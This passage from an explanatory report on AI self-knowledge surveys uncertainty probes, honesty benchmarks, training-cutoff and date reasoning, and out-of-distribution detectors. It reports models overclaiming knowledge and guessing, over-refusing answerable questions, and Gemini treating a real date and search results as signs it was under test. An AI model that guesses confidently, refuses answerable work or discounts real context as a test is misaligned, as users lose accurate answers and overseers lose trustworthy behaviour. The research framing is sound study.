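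Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained the probe on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, and tested it on other sets covering the birth years of notable people, the countries that cities belong to, Olympic gold medals, simple sums, and the school arithmetic word problems in GSM8K. They compared the probe with the percentage confidence that the model stated when asked, and with a text-only predictor. This predictor was trained on the same trivia results, but its only input was a numerical summary of the question's text from a separate model. The table gives the probe's AUROC, with the better of the other two methods' AUROCs in brackets.

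| Model | Trivia | People | Cities | Medals | Simple sums | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 (0.85) | 0.72 (0.63) | 0.73 (0.66) | 0.68 (0.62) | 0.86 (0.62) | 0.53 (0.56) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.83 (0.76) | 0.71 (0.59) | 0.88 (0.69) | 0.77 (0.67) | 0.84 (0.91) | 0.50 (0.60) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.76 (0.81) | 0.80 (0.72) | 0.84 (0.76) | 0.59 (0.62) | 0.84 (0.52) | 0.60 (0.58) |
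| DeepSeek R1 Distill 32B | 0.74 (0.79) | 0.83 (0.71) | 0.88 (0.66) | 0.64 (0.60) | 0.85 (0.50) | 0.55 (0.58) |
| Mistral 7B | 0.80 (0.85) | 0.76 (0.67) | 0.88 (0.71) | 0.65 (0.64) | 0.78 (0.62) | 0.58 (0.56) |
| Ministral 8B | 0.73 (0.79) | 0.68 (0.62) | 0.84 (0.68) | 0.67 (0.63) | 0.84 (0.50) | 0.58 (0.60) |

The probe transferred well to other factual questions. Its AUROC was higher than the better rival method's by 0.06 to 0.12 on questions about people and by 0.07 to 0.22 on questions about cities. On questions about medals, the probe did better in five of the six models, usually by a smaller margin. Stated confidence was often close to chance on the factual sets, even when the activations separated right answers from wrong ones quite well. Outside the word problems, the main exception was Llama 3.3 70B on simple sums, where stated confidence did better than the probe.

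On trivia, the text-only predictor did better for five of the six models, and a more flexible version did better for all six. So when past results cover the same kind of question, an outside observer can do at least as well without seeing the model's activations. The activations helped when the type of question changed. The text-only predictor had presumably learned which trivia topics a model tends to get wrong, and knowing this is less useful for questions about birth years.

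All methods did poorly on the word problems. The probe's AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.60, and training it on more trivia didn't help. A probe trained on the word problems classified 65% to 67% of cases correctly, compared with 50% for the trivia probe, so the activations contain some relevant information, but in a different direction. P(IK) had a similar weakness. Its AUROC on GSM8K was 0.624 after training on trivia alone and 0.752 after Kadavath and colleagues added tasks other than GSM8K to the training.

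A plausible explanation is that a model either has a birth year stored or doesn't, and this can affect its activations as soon as it reads the name. Whether it will solve a word problem depends on steps it hasn't taken yet, which is closer to a question about skill than about a missing fact. The models solved only 11% to 44% of these problems, and the researchers used no special prompts for reasoning, so a probe that followed the model's reasoning step by step might do better.

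The probe may also be partly detecting that a model is about to say "I don't know". Some models gave this reply to some questions, and the researchers counted it as incorrect. These replies fell at the lowest end of the probe's scale. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues didn't alter the direction w to see whether the models' answers changed, so their results show that the information is present, but not whether the models use it. The steering experiments of Ferrando and colleagues show that a model can use something like it.

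### How often models hold back

Whatever signals they contain, models differ enormously in how readily they decline to answer. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, gave 14 models 3,000 questions in four equal groups. These concerned invented entities, events after the training cutoff, obscure facts, and documents from which the researchers had removed the requested value. They scored each model with an Epistemic Honesty Quotient (EHQ):

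EHQ = 0.30 × restraint + 0.45 × avoidance of falsehood + 0.25 × calibration

Restraint is the share of questions on which the model declines or hedges. Avoidance of falsehood is the share on which it doesn't give an unqualified wrong answer. Calibration is 1 minus the expected calibration error on the questions it answers without hedging.

Scores on invented entities ranged from 0.106 to 0.932. No substantive answer about an invented entity can be right, so restraint and avoidance of falsehood are equal, and the score becomes 0.75 × restraint + 0.25 × calibration. Because the score includes calibration, it gives only limits on the rate of restraint. The lowest-scoring model held back on at most 14% of these questions, and the highest-scoring one held back on at least 91%.

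Models that did well on invented entities also tended to do well on obscure facts, with a correlation of 0.91. This agrees with Jung and Gonen's finding that models treat the two alike. Scores on the documents with missing values showed no detectable relation to scores on the other three groups, with correlations between −0.21 and 0.02. Amazon's Nova Pro came first on the documents but tenth on invented entities, while Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet came first on invented entities but eleventh on the documents. With only 14 models, a moderate relation remains possible. But a weak relation would make sense, because reading a text can reveal what it lacks but not what the model's memory lacks. A developer who wants an agent to notice both kinds of gap should test for each separately.

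A model could also score well by refusing too much. Şenol and colleagues checked for this on some of the documents by restoring the missing value. In 95.8% of the paired cases, the models declined to answer when the value was absent and answered correctly when it was present. The other three groups did not check for this. Jung and Gonen's results suggest that they need to, because the models that most often declined questions about invented concepts also tended to decline more questions about common real ones.

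Errors in the marking make the exact figures less certain. Şenol and colleagues used an automatic classifier to label each response, then had two people label a sample of 560. The two people agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.91 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). The classifier's agreement with the human labels was only 0.41 for the four detailed labels and 0.67 for the simpler question of whether the model held back.

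The classifier understated restraint by an average of 14 percentage points, less for Claude models than for the others, and exaggerated the differences between models. Rescoring the sample with human labels left the four Claude models with the four highest overall scores and moved no model more than three places. The broad ordering is therefore more reliable than the size of the gaps.

### Why a model may have the signal and still guess

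The same model can reject an invented concept when asked one question and describe it when asked another. Jung and Gonen tested GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, at its low reasoning setting. When they asked whether an invented term existed, it treated the term as real 4% of the time. When they asked what the term meant, or when or where it originated, it did so 55% to 73% of the time. More reasoning reduced those higher rates to 30% to 44%.

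The 4% figure could partly reflect a general tendency to deny that unusual terms exist. Even so, the model could give a suitable reply but often didn't when the question presupposed that the term was real.

Kalai and colleagues offer an explanation based on how developers train and grade models. A model first learns to imitate text. Text about birthdays contains dates, so a model that always wrote "I don't know" would imitate it badly. They prove that, for facts with no pattern, such as birthdays, a well-calibrated model's error rate will be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If that share is 20%, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

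Later training could teach the model to decline these questions, but the usual tests discourage it. Most give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If the model's chance of being right is p, guessing earns p points on average and declining earns 0, so guessing scores higher whenever p is above 0. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

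Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With t at 0.5, a wrong answer costs 1 point. A model with a 40% chance of being right would then lose 0.2 points on average by guessing, whereas it gains 0.4 under ordinary grading.

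This argument shows that a model with a perfect uncertainty signal would still do best on most tests by ignoring it. It doesn't show how much these tests influence the training of any particular model. Developers also train against guessing. According to Ferrando and colleagues, Google reported training Gemma 2 on examples that encourage refusals. Differences in how developers balance these pressures might explain the wide range of EHQ scores, but Şenol and colleagues didn't compare training methods.

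### How far a signal is enough

An internal uncertainty signal seems to be enough for a model to decide whether to answer a factual question. Before the model writes anything, the signal can distinguish many questions the model will get right from those it will get wrong, and it can cause a refusal. The system also needs a threshold, but that depends on how bad a mistake would be, not on any fact about the model. An agent could stop and read the documentation whenever its signal crossed the threshold its developer had chosen, without having any description of what it knows.

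Reporting the limit is harder. Ferrando and colleagues also asked Gemma 2 whether it was sure it knew a given entity. It leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones. Strengthening or weakening the model's internal familiarity signal, which strongly influenced whether it refused to answer, changed this reply only a little. That is a reason to connect the signal better to the report, but an explicit self-model wouldn't do so. A list of everything a model knows would be impossibly long, and a general statement such as "I am weak on obscure libraries" wouldn't settle whether it knows a particular function.

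Noticing that a document lacks a value requires even less of a self-model. "This file gives no timeout" is a statement about the file, and a person or another model reading the file should reach the same conclusion.

The signal fails when a wrong answer is as familiar as a right one. Suppose the library's developers changed what the function returns for an empty file after the agent's training data ended. The agent may have seen the old behaviour described many times, so its activations would resemble those that precede a correct answer, and repeated samples would agree with each other. The agent would have reason to doubt its answer only if it also considered when its information was collected.

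## Knowing where one's training data end in time

A question about last month's election can seem easy to a model whose training data cover the country and its politicians in detail but end before the election. As with the library function that changed after training, the model would have to notice the problem by reasoning about dates.

### The inference from a date

The reasoning is short:

1. My training data end at date C.
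2. The event happened at date E, which is later than C.
3. Nothing in the text in front of me reports the outcome.
4. So I probably don't know it.

The first premise is about the model, and it belongs to an AI-specific self-model because people don't have training cutoffs. The second needs only a date from the world to compare with C, and the third is about the text. If the question doesn't give a date, the model also has to know today's date, T, to work out when "last month" was. "Today" is an indexical, like "I", and a model with fixed weights can't have learned in training which date the word will refer to when someone uses the model, so it has to get T from its surroundings.

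Facts that last for a while need a slightly different calculation. If facts of a certain kind change at an average rate of r per year, the chance that one learned at C still holds at T is

P(still true) = e^(−r(T − C))

Suppose each function in the agent's library changes once every four years on average, so r is 0.25. Six months after the cutoff, the agent's memory of a function has a 12% chance of being out of date. After 18 months the chance is 31%.

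Two models can need different conclusions from the same evidence. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives a cutoff of July 2025 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and January 2026 for Claude Fable 5. Suppose both read a note that a function changed in October 2025, with no details. Haiku 4.5 can't have learned the new behaviour in training, but Fable 5 may have. The note, the question and today's date are the same for both, so only C can tell them apart. (An agent could do without C by looking up everything that might have changed, at the price of many unnecessary searches.)

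### Finding the cutoff

Developers usually publish a single cutoff date, but a model's knowledge may fade in stages. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) asked models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, scored each answer from 0 to 2, and looked for dates at which a model's average score dropped abruptly. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 until February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Its refusal rate rose from 29% to 47% to 95% over the same three periods. Anthropic's stated cutoff of January 2025 fits the second drop but does not indicate the first.

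Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such partial cutoffs come from different stages of training. However, more than a dozen of the models they tested, from companies including Amazon, Google, Mistral and Moonshot, show a drop in February 2023. That could also mean that the companies shared a source of text, or that the questions became harder from that point on.

Models are often wrong about their own cutoffs. Of the 34 models with a measurable drop, 21 gave a cutoff earlier than their last drop. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B gave September 2021, two years before its measured boundary and nearly three years before the date OpenAI stated. September 2021 was the cutoff of an older OpenAI model, GPT-3.5, so GPT-OSS may have learned the date from text by or about GPT-3.5. A model that places its cutoff this early would doubt many facts that it knows.

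The boundary also depends on the task. Jia (2026), in *HindsightBench*, repeatedly asked models which way the outcome went in a given past month. The last month a model could recall differed by up to 22 months between companies and came up to eight months before the developer's stated cutoff.

### Finding today's date

A model's training text contains evidence about when people wrote it. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, used verb tenses to measure which year a model implicitly treats as current. They gave models the words "In 1960 there", then the same words with other years, and compared the probability of "was" or "were" with that of "is", "are" or "will". They took the first year for which the present and future forms were more likely as the model's current year. Across 13 models that had only learned to predict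 text, that year was within ten months of the training cutoff on average.

They also asked models directly for the current year, and the answers came from a different part of training. Before the open model OLMo 2 had learned to follow instructions, ten wordings of the request produced widely varying years. After fine-tuning on example conversations, all ten produced 2023. When the researchers added 200 to every year in those conversations, the model stated that it was 2223, but its verb tenses still implied 2022.

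A developer can also put the year in the system prompt, the instructions a model reads before a conversation starts. Given the year this way after suitable fine-tuning, a small OLMo 2 model stated the right year for 94.6% of 351 target years, but the tenses it used implied the right year for only 1.7%. Directly editing the weights could change either the stated year or the implied one, but no edit changed both.

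So the tense boundary works like an internal signal that reflects when the training data end without describing the model. The year a model states is separate, more superficial knowledge. van Adrichem and colleagues didn't test whether either one affects which questions a model declines, so the failure to shift verb tenses may matter little in practice. But a model that takes the year its data end (C) to be the current year (T) has a more obvious problem, because it has no reason to think that anything has happened since.

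Many AI developers tell their models the current date. According to Anthropic's *System Prompts*, Claude's website and mobile apps give the model the date at the start of every conversation. That prompt doesn't apply to programs that other developers build on Claude, so our coding agent would have to get the date elsewhere, perhaps from the computer's clock.

Supplying the current date doesn't guarantee that a model will accept it. Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (November 2025) reported that Gemini 3 had refused to accept that the year was 2025 when the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tested it. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a 2026 forum post, quotes Gemini's reasoning in a case where it had both the date, 12 February 2026, and search results from that year. Gemini concluded that the results were "almost certainly simulated" and took the date as further evidence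 that it was being tested. According to the post, Gemini still nearly always reached a reasonable answer, but wasted a lot of effort first. These are anecdotes about one family of models, but they show that a model can have the date in its prompt and still not reason from it.

Models seem to accept false dates more readily when the dates are in the past. Jia labelled economic data with a date 66 months away from the true one and asked models for trading ideas. In all six models from 2026, the level of pessimism varied with the false date. If the label gave a month in a financial crisis, the models tended to predict falls, even when the data came from a calmer time.

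A model may also conclude too quickly that it can't answer, without checking whether the answer is in its prompt. In *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026) wrote fictional events set between 2030 and 2035 and tested methods that retrieve the relevant facts for a model. Even when Llama 3.1 8B had those facts, it still declined to answer 73% of the time on average. Either the late dates or the unfamiliar names may have caused this.

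### Knowing the period but not the facts

*LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang et al., 2026) compares what models know about dated facts with what they claim to know. Its benchmark, FinDendro, contains 2,226 US financial facts from 1999 to 2026, such as the inflation rate in June 2023 or Intel's share price at the end of a month. In one type of question, the model chooses the right value from three or four candidates. In another, each candidate appears twice, once with a claim to know the value and once with an admission of guessing.

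Repeating the previous month's value gives the right answer for 47% of the numerical facts, so Qian and colleagues left those facts out when they measured accuracy. The Federal Reserve left interest rates unchanged in 78% of months, so they also gave rises, cuts and unchanged rates equal weight. 1,340 facts remained, on which guessing would score about 27%.

GPT-5 answered 76% of these correctly but claimed to know only 38% of the full set. The gap persists when both are measured on the same 1,340 facts. GPT-5 denied knowing 46% of those from the period its knowledge covers, yet it chose the right value for 75% of the ones it denied knowing. A strict standard for claiming knowledge may explain part of the gap, since GPT-5 was right 95% of the time when it did claim to know. Choosing from four values is also easier than recalling one unaided.

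GPT-5's accuracy fell close to chance on facts from after the third quarter of 2024, and it denied knowing almost all of them. It was therefore much better at recognising the period it knew nothing about than at recognising which earlier facts it knew.

This might be the date inference at work, but we can't tell from GPT-5, because its knowledge, its claims and its stated cutoff all end at about the same time. The other models are more informative.

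| Model | Knowledge ends | Claims end | Cutoff the model gives | Cutoff the developer gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Q3 2024 | Q3 2024 | October 2024 | September 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Q3 2024 | Q4 2024 | July 2024 | None |
| GPT-4o | Q1 2023 | Q2 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Q2 2021 | Q1 2023 | December 2023 | December 2023 |

Llama's accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021, but it went on claiming knowledge until early 2023. Qian and colleagues conclude that models stop claiming knowledge at a date they believe in, not where their knowledge ends. The table gives this limited support. None of the four models stopped in the quarter of the cutoff it gave, and three stopped within a quarter of the point where their knowledge ended. (GPT-4o's gap grows from one quarter to six under a different threshold, so its dates are less certain.)

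Llama's claims might instead follow how familiar a period is in general. Pęzik and colleagues found that Llama's knowledge of news first dropped in February 2023 and dropped again that September. If its claims do follow familiarity, Llama has a signal for "I have read about this period", which is unreliable for share prices and inflation rates. A single accurate C wouldn't fix that, because Llama's knowledge of exact financial values ends about two years before its knowledge of news. Llama would need separate dates for different subjects, which would amount to a small performance record.

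### Pretending that it is earlier

Telling models what date to assume can greatly change what they claim to know. Qian and colleagues asked models to predict each value, first without a date and then with an instruction to answer as if it were the last day of the month before. The instruction cut GPT-5's claims of prior knowledge from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy barely changed, from 76% to 75%. Llama's claims fell from 63% to zero with no loss of accuracy. Only DeepSeek-V3.2's claims rose, from 37% to 46%.

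So the models' claims depend on more than how well they can retrieve the answer. But this is weak evidence that they reason from their own cutoffs. Anyone asked in May about June's inflation rate should deny knowing it, simply because nobody knows the future. The instruction also asked GPT-5 to pretend, so its denials may reflect obedience rather than self-assessment.

Telling a model to use only knowledge from before a certain date doesn't remove its knowledge of later events, which matters to anyone who tests forecasting on past events. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) gave nine models this instruction and tested them on 470 forecasting questions with known outcomes. Jia cites work on such instructions that found a 52% gap in performance between pretended and true ignorance.

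### A shared signal or general caution

In the honesty tests by Şenol and colleagues, scores for restraint on events after the cutoff correlated at 0.95 with scores for restraint on invented entities across 14 models. We might expect a weaker correlation if models needed a self-model to notice events after their cutoffs but only an unfamiliarity signal to notice invented names, because some models could then be good at one and bad at the other.

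On one reading, the same signal handles questions about events after a model's cutoff and questions about an invented institute. The model has read nothing about either, so both kinds of question may produce the activations that lead it to decline. It would then need neither C nor T. This is the best evidence so far that models can decline questions about events after their cutoffs without a self-model.

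The other explanation for the correlation is that some models are more cautious than others. Şenol and colleagues included no comparable questions about real entities or earlier events, so a model that declined too often would have done well on both groups of questions. The scores also include calibration, which could add to the correlation. Restraint on documents with missing values was almost unrelated to scores on either group, which is evidence against general caution, but a model could still be overcautious whenever it answers from memory.

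Even a perfect correlation across models wouldn't show that each model uses one mechanism for both tasks. A developer who trains a model not to invent people will probably also train it not to invent news, and the model could learn a separate method for each.

A better test would keep the model and the question the same and change only the cutoff stated in the model's instructions. The agent could read that a function changed in October 2025, with its own training data described as ending in July 2025 in one case and January 2026 in the other. A familiarity signal gives no reason to treat the two cases differently, but an agent that uses the date inference should be more willing to rely on its memory in the second. Changing the stated cutoff of some other model instead should not affect its behaviour.

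## Recognising inputs unlike the training data

An input can fall outside what a model has learned regardless of how recent it is. The shipping records might be years old but in a file format that the coding agent has never encountered.

An input is out of distribution when it comes from a different probability distribution over inputs and their right answers than the training data does. This definition is only useful if we also say how the two distributions differ, because every new input differs from every old one in some way.

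### Three ways for the data to change

Let x be an input and y the right answer. The distribution they come from has two parts:

p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x)

In a covariate shift, the inputs look different but the right answers don't change. For example, the records might have semicolons between fields where the training files had commas. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a change from handwritten to typed characters.

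In a semantic shift, an input belongs to a new category, so none of the available answers is right. Li and colleagues imagine giving a picture of an airplane to a program that can only answer "cat" or "dog".

The right answer for a given input can also change, which researchers often call concept shift. Suppose the shipping company redefines status code 4 from "delivered" to "lost". The new files look exactly like the old ones, so the agent could not detect the change from a file alone. The library function whose behaviour changed after the agent's training ended is another example.

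### Unfamiliar inputs and difficult ones

An alarm for unfamiliar inputs can stop an agent from doing a task it is capable of and let it continue with one it will probably fail. For example, an agent can easily read records in a format invented last week if the first line of each file explains that a tilde separates the fields, but the alarm would stop it because the format is new. The alarm would let the agent try to fix a concurrency bug because the training data contained thousands of them, even though the agent usually fails to fix them.

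An estimate of competence is meant to prevent this confusion, but it is also learned in training, so it too can be unreliable on unfamiliar inputs. Kadavath and colleagues saw this when they trained P(IK) on trivia and applied it to other tasks. It ranked arithmetic problems very well, but its probabilities were badly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.194. Adding arithmetic to its training lowered the score to 0.042. When the task was to predict the last word of a passage, P(IK) was almost always low and its Brier score was 0.431, much worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%.

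The model was never trained on the GSM8K word problems. Adding three other tasks to its training improved its overall calibration on GSM8K, but it went from underconfident to overconfident. So a developer who had measured the error on one unfamiliar task couldn't safely apply the same correction to the next.

### Four scores

Most methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs were first built for image classifiers. A classifier computes a number fᵢ(x), called a logit, for each category i, and turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

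p(i | x) = exp(fᵢ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x))

The simplest score is the largest of these probabilities, the maximum softmax probability (MSP):

MSP(x) = maxᵢ p(i | x)

A detector flags the input when the maximum softmax probability (MSP) is low. Like the confidence of the rats that sorted odours, this score rises with distance from a boundary. An input unlike anything in training can lie very far from the boundary, and the classifier will then be very confident about it, so the detector will miss it.

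Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that uses the size of the logits as well as the differences between them. In its simplest form, the energy of an input is

E(x) = −log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x))

and a detector flags inputs with high energy. The two scores are related by

log MSP(x) = E(x) + maxᵢ fᵢ(x)

Suppose a classifier gives one input logits of 10 and 0, and another 5 and −5. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is 0.99995 for both, because with two classes it depends only on the gap between the logits. The energy differs, at about −10 for the first input and −5 for the second. Training tends to lower the energy of inputs like those in the training data, so the second input is more likely to be unlike them.

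One classifier trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gave an MSP of 1.0 to a photograph like those it was trained on and 0.99 to a picture of a house number. The energies were −11.19 and −7.11. Liu, Owens and colleagues set each detector's threshold so that it accepted 95% of familiar images. On average across six unfamiliar datasets, the MSP detector wrongly accepted 51% of images and the energy detector accepted 33%. The gain in AUROC was much smaller, from 0.909 to 0.919.

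A third method uses a generative model, which learns the distribution of the inputs and assigns each input a likelihood p(x), as a language model does for text. The detector flags inputs with low likelihood.

The last score, Mahalanobis distance, measures how far an input's activations h are from their average in training, relative to how much they usually vary:

d(h) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

Here μ is the mean of the training activations and Σ is their covariance matrix, which describes how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. Suppose two independent coordinates each have a mean of 0, with variances of 4 and 0.25, so their standard deviations are 2 and 0.5. In ordinary distance, the point (3, 0) is 3 units from the mean and (0, 1.5) is 1.5 units away. But the first point is 3/2 = 1.5 standard deviations from the mean and the second is 1.5/0.5 = 3, so the second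 is more unusual even though it is nearer.

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) applies Mahalanobis distance to neural networks. The method calculates a separate mean for each category and measures how far an input is from the closest one.

### When the scores mislead

Likelihood can fail completely at this task, though it seems the most principled of the four. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) reports a test of Glow, a generative model trained on the same kind of animal and vehicle photographs. The test measured the model's likelihood for new images in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher likelihood. New photographs of animals and vehicles averaged 3.464 bits, while images of house numbers, which the model had never seen, averaged 2.389. Each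 image has 3,072 dimensions, so the total log-likelihood was about 3,300 bits higher on average for the house numbers, and a detector using this score would have rated them as more like the training data than the new animal and vehicle photographs.

The same thing happened with two other types of generative model and several other pairs of datasets. But a Glow model trained on house numbers didn't assign higher likelihood to the photographs. For a simplified version of Glow, Nalisnick and colleagues traced the effect partly to the lower variance of the house-number images.

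An input can be more likely than any other and still be strange. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most likely sequence of 1,000 tosses is 1,000 heads. Anyone who saw that sequence should still suspect a different coin, because nearly all the probability belongs to the enormous number of sequences with about 600 heads.

Li and colleagues make a more general objection. A detector needs the probability that an input is foreign, and this depends on what foreign inputs are like:

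p(foreign | x) = πq(x) / (πq(x) + (1 − π)p(x))

where q is the distribution of foreign inputs and π is how often they arrive. In one of their examples, familiar inputs are normally distributed around 0 and foreign ones around 2, both with a variance of 1. An input of −3 is very unlikely under p, so a likelihood detector would flag it. But it is about 3,000 times less likely under q, so it is almost certainly familiar. An input of 1 looks ordinary and is equally likely to have come from either source.

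They object to classifier-based scores for a related reason. A classifier learns only what it needs to tell its own categories apart. They trained one on airplanes, cats and trucks, which it identified with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. It had learned nothing that separated dogs from cats, and Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. The MSP can also flag familiar images as foreign, because a familiar image that contains two objects can make a classifier uncertain. It distinguished such images from foreign ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

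They found similar failures in language. A model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another accepted over 95% of examples from a different dataset, SNLI. But SNLI uses the same three answers as the training data, so the model may have been right to accept many of these examples. Accepting them is an error if the aim is to detect data from a different dataset, but not necessarily if the aim is to predict when the model will fail.

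### What the training data cannot settle

Even a better algorithm could not always learn to detect foreign inputs from familiar ones alone. Suppose every training input is a number between 0 and 1, and the next input is 1.2. It may have come from the same source, which rarely produces such values, or from a different one, and the training data fit both explanations.

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) develops a formal theory of this problem. It defines detection as learnable if some algorithm, given only familiar examples, approaches the lowest achievable error as the number of examples grows, for every pair of familiar and foreign distributions under consideration. The paper proves that this is impossible for any non-trivial detector if all pairs are allowed. One obstacle is that the two distributions can overlap. When an input could come from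 either, the best decision depends on how common foreign inputs are, and familiar examples contain no information about that.

They also prove that detection is sometimes impossible to learn even when familiar and foreign inputs don't overlap. It becomes learnable under further conditions, such as when foreign images clearly differ from familiar ones in both subject and style. They conclude that no single algorithm will work everywhere.

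Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) are more optimistic. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, they show that detection is learnable if a fixed minimum distance separates familiar inputs from foreign ones. Their algorithm considers every pair of distributions that could have produced the training examples, and accepts an input only if it is foreign in none of those pairs. But someone has to supply the minimum distance, and the training data can't confirm it.

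Training a classifier on examples from outside its categories helps it recognise other outside inputs only if they resemble those examples. Li and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise keyboards, porcupines and "anything else", using cups and skyscrapers as the examples of anything else. It then rejected bottles and cans but had trouble with hamsters and mice. They also tested training a classifier to be uncertain about images from outside its categories. This improved detection on most of their tests of new categories, but it cut accuracy by more than 10% on familiar categories whose appearance had changed. A system that doubts every unfamiliar input may therefore get worse at handling the ones it could have classified correctly.

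Bayesian methods come closer to measuring competence. Miani (2026), in *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong*, varies a network's weights in directions that leave its outputs on the training data roughly unchanged, then checks whether its output on a new input changes. If it does, the training data didn't determine the answer. Miani reports state-of-the-art detection in large models. Li and colleagues object that uncertainty about the weights shrinks as training data accumulate, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. This is a serious problem for detecting unfamiliar inputs, but it matters less for checking whether an agent's training determined its answer, though that answer can still be wrong.

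### Language models and agents

Researchers who study image classifiers usually know which images they trained on. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) describes the standard experiment, in which a small model learns from one dataset and the unfamiliar examples come from another. Language models learn from so much varied text that, according to *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026), the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs has become blurry. Their developers also often don't disclose the training text.

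A model's likelihoods don't reliably show whether it was trained on a given text. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) explains that auditors usually expect a model to assign a higher likelihood to text it trained on, but language is repetitive, so a new text made of common phrases can score as well as one from the training data. The paper corrects for this by also considering how uncertain the model was about each next token.

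Many researchers therefore choose a narrower reference. *AP-OOD* (2026) considers a model trained to summarise news that receives a cooking recipe. The underlying language model's training data probably included many recipes, but recipes differ from the news articles it was trained to summarise. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) instead studies natural shifts in the prompts that users send to deployed models.

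*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an agent's own actions can also alter its environment and create feedback loops. It also lists changes in the tools an agent calls, outdated information in its stored memory, and contexts longer than any in its training. Our agent could meet all of these in one repair. Its own edits, for instance, could leave the program in a state that no human programmer would have produced.

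Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *GEM*, tested methods for detecting unfamiliar tasks on an agent that operates phones and computers by looking at the screen. They trained the agent on tasks from more than 70 Android apps and drew unfamiliar tasks from eight other datasets. With thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar tasks, the best existing method still accepted 32% to 49% of unfamiliar ones, depending on the type of device.

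Their own method, GEM, measures how far each input's activations are from the training average. These distances form clusters, so GEM accepts an input whose distance is close to the centre of any cluster and flags the rest. It classified 90% to 100% of inputs correctly on the eight datasets, and made no errors on five.

These results measure how well GEM identifies which dataset an input came from, which may be easier than predicting whether the agent will fail. Within the training dataset, the agent generally did better on inputs farther from the average. Wu and colleagues suggest that inputs near the edge are harder to confuse with one another. If so, using distance to measure difficulty would have led the agent to rank the inputs in roughly the wrong order.

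The choice of reference data also matters. GEM's accuracy on smartphone tasks fell to 33% with two models that had already seen most of the smartphone datasets in earlier training. Wu and colleagues count this as weaker detection, but those tasks weren't really foreign to these models. (Two other models did about as badly, which the researchers attribute to their coarser processing of images, so earlier exposure may not be the whole explanation.)

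Even an imperfect alarm can be useful when help is available. When the agent passed flagged inputs to GPT-4o, a larger model, its success rate on individual steps rose from 49.4% to 58.8%. The comparison was with the same agent working alone, so some of the gain might have come from consulting GPT-4o, regardless of which inputs were flagged.

### "This is outside my training data"

A Mahalanobis distance depends on a system's training, because μ and Σ come from the training data. But like the predictor built from model M's past repairs, it doesn't represent the system it depends on.

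The claim "This is outside my training data" refers to the speaker's own training. To have good grounds for it, an agent would need to know that it learned from data, that a novelty score compares the input with that data, and that the score is its own. It would also need some reason to think the comparison was accurate, and few language models have a list of their training data. An agent usually has better grounds for saying "I don't recognise this format".

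What would the agent gain by understanding its score? Suppose a file scores above the threshold, and files with such scores lead to a faulty repair 30% of the time. An undetected fault costs 100 minutes. Asking the developer costs 10 minutes and removes the risk. Working slowly, by testing the repair on a few records first, costs 2 minutes and catches 90% of faults at no further cost. The expected costs are:

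| Action | Tests catch 90% of faults | Tests catch none |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed at once | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Proceed slowly | 5 minutes | 32 minutes |
| Ask the developer | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |

If the file has an odd separator, mistakes will show up as garbled fields, so the agent should proceed slowly. If it has an undocumented status code, the program may run without errors while misreporting every lost parcel, so the agent should ask. The score and the risk are the same in both cases. The agent has to know why the file is unfamiliar and whether it would notice a mistake, but those are mostly facts about the file and the tests. In their survey of metacognition, Liu and colleagues distinguish this kind of knowledge, about when and why a strategy is suitable, from a learner's knowledge of itself.

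Knowing about its own training would help the agent when the score is out of date. Suppose the developer trains the agent on the new format but forgets to recalculate μ and Σ. The detector may keep flagging every file, and an agent that only obeyed the threshold would keep asking for help. An agent that understood the score as a comparison with its earlier training data could discount it on learning of the update.

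It would also help the agent choose whom to ask. A second copy of the same model has the same gaps, and a different model trained on similar text probably shares many of them, but the developer who designed the file format doesn't. A high score gives the agent a reason to look for help, but doesn't indicate who learned from different data.

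## Knowing which skills one fails at

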